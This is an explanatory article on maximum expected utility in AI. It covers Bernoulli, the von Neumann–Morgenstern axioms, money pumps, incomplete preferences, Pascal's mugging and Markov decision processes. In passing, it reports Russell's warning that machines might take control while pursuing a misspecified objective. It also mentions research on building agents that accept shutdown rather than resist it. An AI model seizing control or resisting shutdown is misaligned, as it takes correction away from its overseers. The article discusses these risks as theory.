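# Maximum expected utility in artificial intelligence: planning, reinforcement learning and the risks of optimisation

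## What does it mean for a machine to maximise expected utility, and how did AI come to adopt the idea?

Maximum expected utility (MEU) is a rule for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. Someone who follows it lists the possible results of each action, gives each result a number for how good it would be, averages those numbers, weighting each by how likely the result is, and takes the action with the highest average. The rule grew out of seventeenth-century writing on gambling, and in the twentieth century economists put it at the centre of their theory of rational choice. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted it, and it now underlies most work on planning under uncertainty and on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what to do from trial and feedback.

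### The terms and the formula

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The word implies little about how an agent works inside, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies it to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats (Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*). An outcome is one way things may turn out after an action. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is according to the preferences of the agent or its designer.

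Probability here means degree of belief. Some statisticians reserve the word for how often an event occurs in a long series of similar events, so they cannot assign a probability to an event that belongs to no such series. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) gives the example of the discovery of room-temperature superconductivity before 2000. A person can still hold a degree of belief about such an event, given what they know, and revise it by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. Most practical decisions involve at least some events of this kind, and MEU requires a probability for each one.

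A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. For an agent that acts only once, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome given *a*) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Under the MEU principle, a rational agent chooses an action for which this number is highest. Russell and Song (2021), in the lecture *Rational Decisions*, add the qualification "given its knowledge". An agent that chose well on what it knew has chosen rationally even if things then go badly.

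### A delivery robot's choice

Suppose that a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The fast route has a 90% chance of taking 20 minutes and a 10% chance of taking 90. The steady route always takes 40. Let the utilities be 100 for arriving in 20 minutes, 80 for 40 minutes and 0 for 90 minutes. Then:

- fast route: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- steady route: 1 × 80 = 80

The robot should take the fast route. But if the parcel is urgent medicine and arriving after 90 minutes is worth −200, the fast route's expected utility falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70, and the steady route is better. The two routes tie when arriving after 90 minutes is worth −100. The fast route takes 27 minutes on average whatever the parcel contains, so a robot that only minimised its average travel time would still choose that route when carrying the medicine.

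Both sets of utilities rank the three outcomes in the same order but lead to different choices of route. As Russell and Song point out, an agent that plans only for the worst case needs just the order of the outcomes, but one that averages also needs the sizes of the differences between their utilities to be meaningful.

*One-Off Decisions* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) describes the textbook method of assigning utilities, which sets the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0, then places every other outcome by comparing it with gambles between those two. A utility of 80 for the 40-minute trip means that the agent is indifferent between that trip for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 20 minutes and a 20% chance of 90. The fast route offers a 90% chance of 20 minutes, so the agent prefers it. If the worst outcome drops to −200 and the other utilities stay the same, 80 lies 280/300 of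 the way up the scale. The gamble then needs about a 93% chance of success to match the 40-minute trip, which is more than the fast route offers.

In Poole and Mackworth's example, a robot must choose a route and decide whether to wear pads. The short way carries a 20% risk of an accident and the long way a 1% risk. Pads make an accident less damaging but add weight. Wearing them raises the robot's expected utility from 80.6 to 83 on the short way, but lowers it from 79.2 to 74.55 on the long way. The robot therefore has to make the two decisions together, and its best policy is to take the short way with pads.

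An agent can satisfy the principle without doing any of this arithmetic. Russell and Song mention a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which contains no utilities or probabilities. A delivery robot with the single instruction "always take the fast route" also does what a maximiser with the first set of utilities would do. So the claim that a machine maximises expected utility may be about its behaviour or about the calculation that produces that behaviour, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

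### From lotteries to a theory of choice

Arnauld and Nicole (1662) described the idea of weighing value by probability at the end of their textbook, *Logic*. They complained that people consider only the size of the good they want or the harm they fear, and gave the example of a princess who had heard of people crushed by a falling roof and would enter no house until someone had inspected it. They advised considering the probability of a good or evil as well as the good or evil itself. If ten players stake a crown each and one takes everything, each player may win nine crowns or lose one, but losing is nine times as likely, so the game is fair. A lottery whose organiser keeps a tenth of the stakes is unfair to every player.

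Arnauld and Nicole measured the gains and losses in their games in money. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected that the same sum is worth different amounts to different people. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (the title of the 1954 English translation), he imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability. Its average payout is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. He explained this by proposing that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. When a person with wealth *x* gains a small amount d*x*, their utility rises by *b* d*x*/*x*, for some constant *b*. Adding up these gains makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth, so it rises more and more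 slowly as wealth grows.

Bernoulli applied this to a merchant in St Petersburg who expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the voyage, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, so a merchant maximising expected money should refuse. Bernoulli calculated that a merchant maximising expected utility should insure if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles, and that anyone with more than about 14,243 rubles gains expected utility by selling him the policy. Both sides can therefore benefit, even though the merchant loses money on average. Schmeidler and Wakker, in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, note that writers usually credit Bernoulli with the concept of expected utility. He used it to resolve the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game has an infinite average payout but hardly anyone would pay much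 to play.

Bernoulli had assumed that people have a utility function. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent has one if its preferences meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A all at once.

### Why AI researchers dropped decision theory

Although von Neumann was also a leading figure in the development of the computer, AI and decision theory (the study of rational choice under uncertainty) developed separately at first. AI researchers settled on rationality, rather than likeness to human thought, as their main idea of intelligence. But Russell and Norvig (2020), in *What Is AI?*, describe the rational agents of the early decades as logical ones, which formed definite plans to reach specific goals. In such a program, a fact is true or false and a plan either reaches its goal or fails, so there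 is no natural place for a plan that works nine times in ten.

Medicine was an exception, because diagnosis is plainly uncertain. Several early programs applied Bayes's rule to patients' symptoms, and some worked very well. Henrion and colleagues report that one system for acute abdominal pain averaged more than 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians.

The difficulty was the number of probabilities required. If a patient can have any combination of *n* diseases, there are 2ⁿ possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the program needs the probability of every combination of *m* symptoms, which comes to 2ⁿ × (2ᵐ − 1) numbers. Ten diseases and ten symptoms already require more than a million. Designers avoided this by assuming that each patient has exactly one disease and that, given the disease, the symptoms occur independently of one another. This reduces the million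 to 109, but doctors know the assumptions are false, and critics called the result "Idiot's Bayes".

By the early 1970s many researchers had concluded that decision theory was intractable in its full form and that its simple form could not express the structure of human knowledge. Henrion and colleagues suspect that it also lost favour because many of the early programs had poor user interfaces and fitted badly into a doctor's working day.

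Expert systems had also emerged as an attractive rival. They stored knowledge as if-then rules, and their designers attached numbers to the rules where they needed to represent uncertainty. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used "certainty factors" between −1 and 1. These in effect treated all infections as equally common, although diseases can differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude. This seemed like an advantage because nobody had to estimate how common each disease was. MYCIN's developers had intended the scheme as an approximation to probability, which they thought was out of reach. Szolovits and Pauker similarly recall in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that many builders of medical programs took Bayesian probability as the norm but thought it impractical.

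### The hungry monkey

Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, tried to bring decision theory back into planning. They started from a standard puzzle in which a hungry monkey is in a room with bananas hanging from the ceiling and a box that it can push. A logical planner produces a plan in which the monkey walks to the box, pushes it under the bananas, climbs up and eats. If there are four boxes, the planner finds four such plans but has no basis for choosing among them.

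Feldman and Sproull gave eating a utility of 200 and subtracted an amount for each action: 1 for each unit of distance walked, 20 for climbing, 5 for eating, and so on. The program could then pick the plan with the highest total. They next supposed that some boxes were cardboard and would collapse. If *p* is the probability that a box is wooden, the plan's expected utility is *p* times its utility when the monkey eats plus (1 − *p*) times its utility when the box gives way. This let the program accept a longer walk for a box that was more likely to hold. In their layout, one of the less convenient boxes became the best choice once its probability of being wooden exceeded its rival's by more than 11 percentage points. The planners of the day could not represent that trade-off. Feldman and Sproull wrote that "we do not guarantee good outcomes, only good strategies", and the monkey might still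 not eat on a given occasion.

Feldman and Sproull acknowledged that the approach added little for some problems. For a program that proves theorems, any proof may do, so a utility function would not help it choose between them. Applying Bayes's rule could also still require a huge number of conditional probabilities, as it had in the medical programs. They had shown what a planner could do with probabilities and utilities, but they had no general way of supplying the probabilities.

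### Belief networks and influence diagrams

That came in the 1980s, above all from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows showing which quantities directly depend on others. For each quantity, the designer supplies probabilities given only the quantities with arrows leading into it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of every combination. Henrion and colleagues draw a network of five quantities. If each has a yes-or-no value, a full table of combinations needs 31 independent numbers, while the network needs 12. The difference grows quickly with size, because in a large domain most things don't directly affect most others.

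Belief networks also resolved the complaint about expressiveness. Suppose a man is sneezing and may have a cold or an allergy. If a cat walks in, the allergy becomes more likely and the cold less likely. A belief network produces this inference without extra rules, whereas the designer of a rule-based system has to add them by hand.

An influence diagram adds decisions and a utility to the same picture. Henrion and colleagues show one for a heart patient who must decide whether to have an artery scan and whether to have surgery. It also includes uncertain quantities, such as the extent of the disease and a future heart attack, and a final node for value, which depends on years of life, quality of life and cost. A program can use such a diagram to work out which decisions have the highest expected utility. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and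 Henrion, 1988) presented both kinds of diagram in a survey of the renewed interest in decision theory within AI. The old objection about computation had become much weaker but had not disappeared. Szolovits and Pauker note that exact calculation still becomes unmanageable when a network has many interlocking paths, and that the faster approximate methods are not guaranteed to be accurate.

### The standard model

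Once AI used probability as well as goals, its methods looked much like those of neighbouring fields. Russell calls the shared approach the standard model, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route-finder receives a destination and a travel time for each road, and searches for the fastest path. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and learns a policy to maximise its total reward over time. Russell finds the same pattern in other fields. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

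The differences are mostly in sign and vocabulary. For the robot carrying the medicine, an engineer might assign a cost of 0 to a 20-minute trip, 20 to a 40-minute trip and 300 to a 90-minute trip. The fast route would then have an expected cost of 30 and the steady route 20, so the robot would take the steady route, as it did with utilities.

In each of these fields the objective comes from outside the machine. If the robot's designer assigns a utility of 0 to a late delivery of medicine when the right value is −200, the robot will take the fast route, and a faster processor won't correct the error. Russell expects errors of this kind to make the standard model untenable as machines take on tasks in the open world, and he proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

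### A norm, a design method and a prediction

People who appeal to MEU may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one of them can leave the others untouched.

As a norm, MEU concerns how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and preferences, so evidence that people choose differently does not refute it. Psychologists have found pervasive inconsistencies in human judgment, which Henrion and colleagues treat as a reason to use the theory as an aid, much as weakness at mental arithmetic is a reason to own a calculator. A critic of the norm has to show that a reasonable agent could knowingly depart from it.

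As a design method, MEU means that engineers write down the utilities and let the machine find the behaviour. The method succeeds if the resulting machines work. Russell and Norvig concede that always taking the optimal action is not feasible in complex environments, so any real design only approximates optimal behaviour. MYCIN's builders were consistent in rejecting the method while still regarding probability as the ideal.

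The prediction is that sufficiently capable machines will behave as maximisers of something. Russell's warning that machines might take control in pursuit of a badly specified objective depends on a version of it, since the danger lies in what the machines would do. Neither the norm nor the design method is enough to establish the prediction. Engineers may train a system on rewards and get only a set of habits that happened to score well. They may also build a system that has no utility function but acts as though it had one, as the tic-tac-toe table does.

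## Why should a rational agent maximise expected utility?

Averaging over an action's possible results is only one way to judge it. A cautious agent might consider only the worst result, and a hopeful one only the best. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued for averaging without assuming that agents have utilities. They listed four axioms about an agent's preferences between gambles, and proved that an agent satisfying all four chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The case for MEU as a norm therefore depends on whether a rational agent must satisfy the axioms.

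### The four axioms

In this theory, a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with only one possible outcome. Let X, Y and Z be any lotteries.

- Completeness: the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
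- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance *p* of Y (and otherwise Z), for every *p* above 0.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact statement of the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function *u* such that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when

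Σ L(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ M(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

where L(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery L. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The converse also holds, since anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. A critic of MEU therefore has to reject at least one of them.

### From preferences to numbers

The proof builds the utility function from the agent's choices. Completeness and transitivity allow the agent to rank the outcomes from best to worst. We set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility, so the delivery robot's 40-minute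 trip, worth 80 out of 100 with an ordinary parcel, has a utility of 0.8.

Suppose a lottery gives the robot a 50% chance of the 40-minute trip and a 50% chance of the 90-minute one. By independence, the robot is indifferent to replacing the 40-minute trip with the gamble it considers equally good. The lottery then amounts to a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The same substitution turns any lottery into a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the robot prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

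The numbers summarise preferences that the agent already has, so the theorem doesn't determine what the agent should prefer. A robot that wanted every parcel to arrive late could satisfy all four axioms. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point with three pizza toppings, which an agent can consistently rank in any of six orders. The numbers also can't show whether one agent's preferences are stronger than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two people who rank three holidays identically and accept the same gambles between them. One may love the top-ranked holiday while the other merely dislikes it less than the rest.

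### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, which is more reasonable for dice than for wars or illnesses. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together. He assumed that an agent can rank acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If the agent would win the same prize for a correct bet on rain or on a strike, and it prefers to bet on rain, then it treats rain as more probable.

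Several conditions make these comparisons consistent. The most important is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. Savage described a businessman considering whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing. Savage also required that the agent can divide the world into events as fine as anyone likes, for instance by imagining a long run of coin tosses. Comparing rain with these events determines a single number for its probability. He proved that an agent meeting his conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility using one probability function and a utility function.

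These probabilities describe what the agent believes, and they may be badly wrong. A robot can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while being nearly certain that a collapsed bridge is still standing. The related "Dutch book" argument also concerns only consistency. Someone who assigns a probability of 60% to rain and 60% to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. They spend $1.20 and receive $1 whatever the weather.

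### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms, even for an agent that doesn't find them appealing, is that an agent that violates them can lose something it values and get nothing in return.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of an academic in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The academic pays to switch from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full, and ends up with his original offer, $60 poorer.

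An obvious objection is that he should have seen this coming. If he knew all the offers in advance, he would stop before completing the circle. Gustafsson accepts the objection and rearranges the offers. In the new version, the dean begins by asking for $20 to end the meeting and leave the full professorship alone. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if he refuses that, for the assistant post, both free of charge. The academic reasons backwards:

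1. At the last offer he would accept the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship.
2. At the offer before it, he would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate one.
3. So at the start he is choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. He thinks the full professorship worth the extra $20, and pays.

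He has paid to keep something he could have kept for free by refusing every offer. He made this loss because he looked ahead, and paying was sensible given his preferences, so Gustafsson blames the preferences. Gustafsson does not mind that such deans are rare, because he thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on their situation. That is a reasonable view of a norm, but it would not support a prediction that machines will lose their cyclic preferences. That prediction requires something in their training or surroundings that penalises those preferences. Levine suggests that competition may do this over time.

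Arbital extends the argument from trades to budgets. Suppose a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as he can. He spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved more lives with less money. If he could not save more lives by spending his budget differently, then his choices look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

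### Can a reasonable agent have cyclic preferences?

One challenge to transitivity is that people may compare different pairs of options by different qualities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone compares the first two of three cars by speed, the second and third by safety, and the first and third by beauty. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others see no reason why the three preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that how desirable a car is can't depend on which other car it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer would be getting, a full description of the option should include that change.

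This reply defends transitivity, but it needs a limit. Gustafsson considers a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as a different outcome when the alternative was mountaineering, because it is then cowardly. That seems fair, but if every difference in the alternatives made a different outcome, no series of choices could violate transitivity. Gustafsson therefore separates two outcomes only if a rational agent may care about the difference between them. Such an agent may care about cowardice, but not about the mere presence of another option. The axioms then rely on a judgment about which concerns are reasonable, although their supporters often present them as neutral between all goals.

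### The Allais choices and independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices that lead many people to violate independence. They are easiest to follow as a draw of one ticket from a hundred:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
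| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, because option 1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer option 4 to option 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of *u*. Preferring option 1 to option 2 requires *u* > 0.10 + 0.89*u*, so 0.11*u* > 0.10. Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires 0.10 > 0.11*u*. These contradict each other for every value of *u*, so supposing, as Bernoulli did, that extra money matters less to the rich does not help. In the table, options 1 and 2 have the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do options 3 and 4. Without that column the two choices are identical, so independence requires anyone who prefers option 1 to option 2 to prefer option 3 to option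 4 as well.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg found a similar conflict with Savage's theory. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and one ball is drawn. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. These people seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't know.

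One can defend MEU by redescribing the outcomes, as with the cowardly stay at home. On this view, winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing, because the agent regrets the choice. This may be true of some people, but an agent that feels no regret can still have the Allais preferences.

Gustafsson offers a money pump instead. Using Allais's figures, suppose an agent holds option 4, which gives it an 11% chance of drawing one of tickets 1–11 and then a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Suppose also that it prefers a sure $1 million to that 10-in-11 chance because it likes certainty. A trader asks for a small fee to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will wait to see whether the ticket is one of the first eleven and, if so, offer a sure $1 million in exchange. The agent knows that it would accept, which would turn option 4 into option 3. It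 prefers option 4 minus the fee to option 3, so it pays, even though it could have kept option 4 for free by refusing both offers. If the agent instead prefers the 10-in-11 chance to the sure $1 million, a trader can exploit it with a similar sequence starting from option 1.

The agent could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to refuse both offers. Gustafsson objects that when the second offer comes, the agent will prefer the million, so refusing would go against its own preference. If the resolution changes that preference, the agent has avoided the loss by abandoning the attitude the argument was directed against.

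The money pump argument is persuasive to anyone who agrees that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, an assumption that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. But a person with the Allais preferences may care about the pattern of risks across the whole gamble, including outcomes that can no longer happen. For them, separability is close to independence applied over time, and they have the same reason to reject both. The money pump shows that they need to be able to keep to a plan, but not that they are wrong to want one.

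### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

Completeness, the axiom that is easiest to overlook, is probably also the hardest to defend. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law and does not want to judge either at least as good as the other. This differs from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever pays a dollar more, but an extra dollar is unlikely to settle the choice between music and law.

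Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tests for what he calls a preferential gap by adding a small bonus to one option. Imagine someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and who still has none when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent these preferences if the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. The egg and the album would need equal utilities, so the egg with a dollar would have to be preferred to the album. A person with such a gap can still choose between the two, perhaps at random, so the gap is detected by checking whether a small bonus changes what they pick.

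In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the economist Robert Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents that cannot compare every pair of options. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. In such a theory, a utility function can still give a higher number to whichever option the agent prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of his theorems as first stated and showed that it holds under stronger assumptions.

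An agent with gaps in its preferences could trade its way to a loss. Suppose it holds the egg. Since it prefers neither the egg nor the album, it may swap the egg for the album. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, for the same reason, and end up a dollar worse off. Unlike the academic with the cyclic preferences, though, it has no preference for either trade. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would then keep the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it has none between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

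Gustafsson again appeals to separability, the assumption that choices should depend only on what can still happen. On that view, once the egg has gone, having had it is a sunk cost, so the second swap is permissible and the mistake must be the first one. From this he derives a rule of caution about first swaps, then constructs a longer series of offers in which a cautious agent with gaps has to pay for what it could have kept. But separability seems less plausible here than in the Allais case. People usually warn against attending to sunk costs because it leads to worse results, but Thornley's agent avoids a loss by remembering the egg. Unlike the resolute gambler, it also never has to refuse something it prefers.

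### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley argued mainly against the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that mathematical "coherence theorems" prove any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. He argued that the theorems people cite do not prove this. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms are liable to such losses, but they depend on assumptions, such as separability, that a critic can deny.

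Some readers thought Thornley had merely chosen a narrow definition. One commenter on his essay wrote that these were obviously theorems about coherence and that completeness was a reasonable assumption. The commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system that lacked completeness and did not seem foolish. Thornley answered that even on a looser definition, none of the theorems establishes the claim about losses. He is right, but the commenter's challenge is still fair, because an agent that can avoid losses is not necessarily useful.

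*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a more specific reply. Wentworth had once defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that never trades mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. He and Lorell argue that such an agent misses opportunities. Suppose it has mushroom, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and trades only when it strictly prefers the new pizza. If someone offers it anchovy for mushroom and then pepperoni for anchovy, it will refuse the first offer and never get the pepperoni. It would do better by its original preferences if it committed in advance to a more complete set.

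In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the agent's short-sighted trading rule. An agent that has the same gaps in its preferences but looks ahead can accept the anchovy in order to trade it for pepperoni later. Wentworth objected that real agents may not know which trades will become available. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first trade as a lottery, such as a 50% chance of being able to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If the agent has no preference between that lottery and keeping the mushroom, neither choice is a mistake.

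Petersen (2023) proved formal versions of this kind of reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent considers whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Its preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

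The preferences of an agent like this may not stay incomplete. Each time it picks the album over the egg, it restricts what it may choose later, and its behaviour may come to look like that of a maximiser. Petersen likens it to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could equally well have gone to the water. For agents that do not foresee their later choices, Petersen proved that the gaps in their preferences stay open if no new options appear, and close only up to a limit if new ones do. Thornley, who hopes to use such gaps to build machines that accept shutdown, concedes that an agent with gaps may have no reason to resist someone filling them in.

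Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they fail if completeness fails. That is true of the versions of the axioms that the theorem needs. But Gustafsson's money pumps against cyclic preferences and for a weaker form of independence do not assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore still has good reason to avoid cyclic ones.

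### Continuity and enormous stakes

Some people seem to value certain things infinitely more than others. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for the second bar, which violates continuity. The usual reply is that people accept such risks all the time, for instance when they cross a road to buy sweets. Gustafsson adds that someone who ranked death infinitely low would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of it, and the same sum to remove a risk a trillion times smaller. He admits that this is only "almost a money-pump argument", because the payment does buy a tiny amount of safety.

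Unlimited utilities cause another problem. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ ducats if this happens on toss *n*. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds one ducat to the average payout, and the total is infinite. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the game is worth only 4 ducats to a player who has nothing else. But in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite too, for example if the prize for heads on toss *n* has a *utility* of 2ⁿ. Any chance of playing this game, even one in a trillion, also has infinite expected utility, so the agent prefers that chance to every ordinary good, which violates continuity. An agent that applies MEU to such games can therefore satisfy continuity only if its utility function has an upper limit.

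Finite stakes can also cause this problem. In a puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises an enormous benefit in return. Suppose the five dollars are worth 1 unit of utility, the promised benefit is worth 10²⁰ units, and you think there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the stranger is telling the truth. Paying then has an expected gain of almost 100,000 units. If you become more sceptical, the stranger can promise more, and can always promise enough to make paying worthwhile unless your probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's determine how sceptical you should be.

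A limit on utility solves the problem. If nothing can be more than a billion units better than the present, the stranger's offer is worth at most a millionth of a unit. But the limit makes agents that are already doing well too cautious. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and an agent's situation is worth 0.9995. The agent will refuse any gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst outcome, however many lives it would otherwise save, because the gamble's expected utility cannot exceed 0.999.

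Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities, but this means giving up MEU. It also allows many small risks to add up to a large one. An agent that ignores anything less likely than one in a million could accept a million separate one-in-two-million risks of death, giving it about a 39% chance of dying. Limiting utility changes the theory less, but it requires a judgment about how good things can get, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not provide.

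### How strong is the case?

MEU is most convincing for an agent that already knows how it would trade off everything at stake, faces risks of moderate size, and will make many related choices. Such an agent has little to gain by departing from the rule, and the money pumps show how it could lose. Someone with the Allais preferences can still avoid such losses by judging whole plans and keeping to them. That is a burden a maximiser does not have, but calling them irrational goes too far.

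The case is weaker for an agent that cannot compare all its options. Such an agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility function, so the arguments do not prove that every rational agent maximises expected utility. They give an agent with complete preferences strong reasons to choose by expected utility, but an agent may not need complete preferences to be rational.

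## How does a planner find the best course of action?

The delivery robot chose a route once, and that choice settled the outcome. Most agents act repeatedly, and each action changes what they can do later. Paying to repair a machine, for example, loses money today and is worthwhile only because of what the machine will earn afterwards. A planner is a program that uses a model of how actions change the world to choose actions. To judge an action, it has to work out how good the resulting situations are, which depends on what the agent will do in them.

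### Markov decision processes

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. It has five parts:

- a set of states, each a description of how things stand
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance of moving to state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*
- rewards R(*s*, *a*), the number the agent receives for taking action *a* in state *s*
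- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

Consider a factory machine that is either working or worn, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run | 10 | Working (50%) or worn (50%) |
| Worn | Run | 2 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −5 | Working |

The model is "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. If every repair made the machine wear out faster, the designer could add the number of past repairs to the state. The model would be larger but still an MDP.

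The utility of a whole course of events is its return, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where *r*₁ is the first reward, *r*₂ the second and so on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first has about a third of the first reward's weight. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process has no end. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 100 at every step both add up to infinity, so the agent could not compare them. It could compare average rewards instead, but the textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* points out that a reward of 1,000,000 followed by 1s for ever has the same average as 0 followed by 1s for ever.

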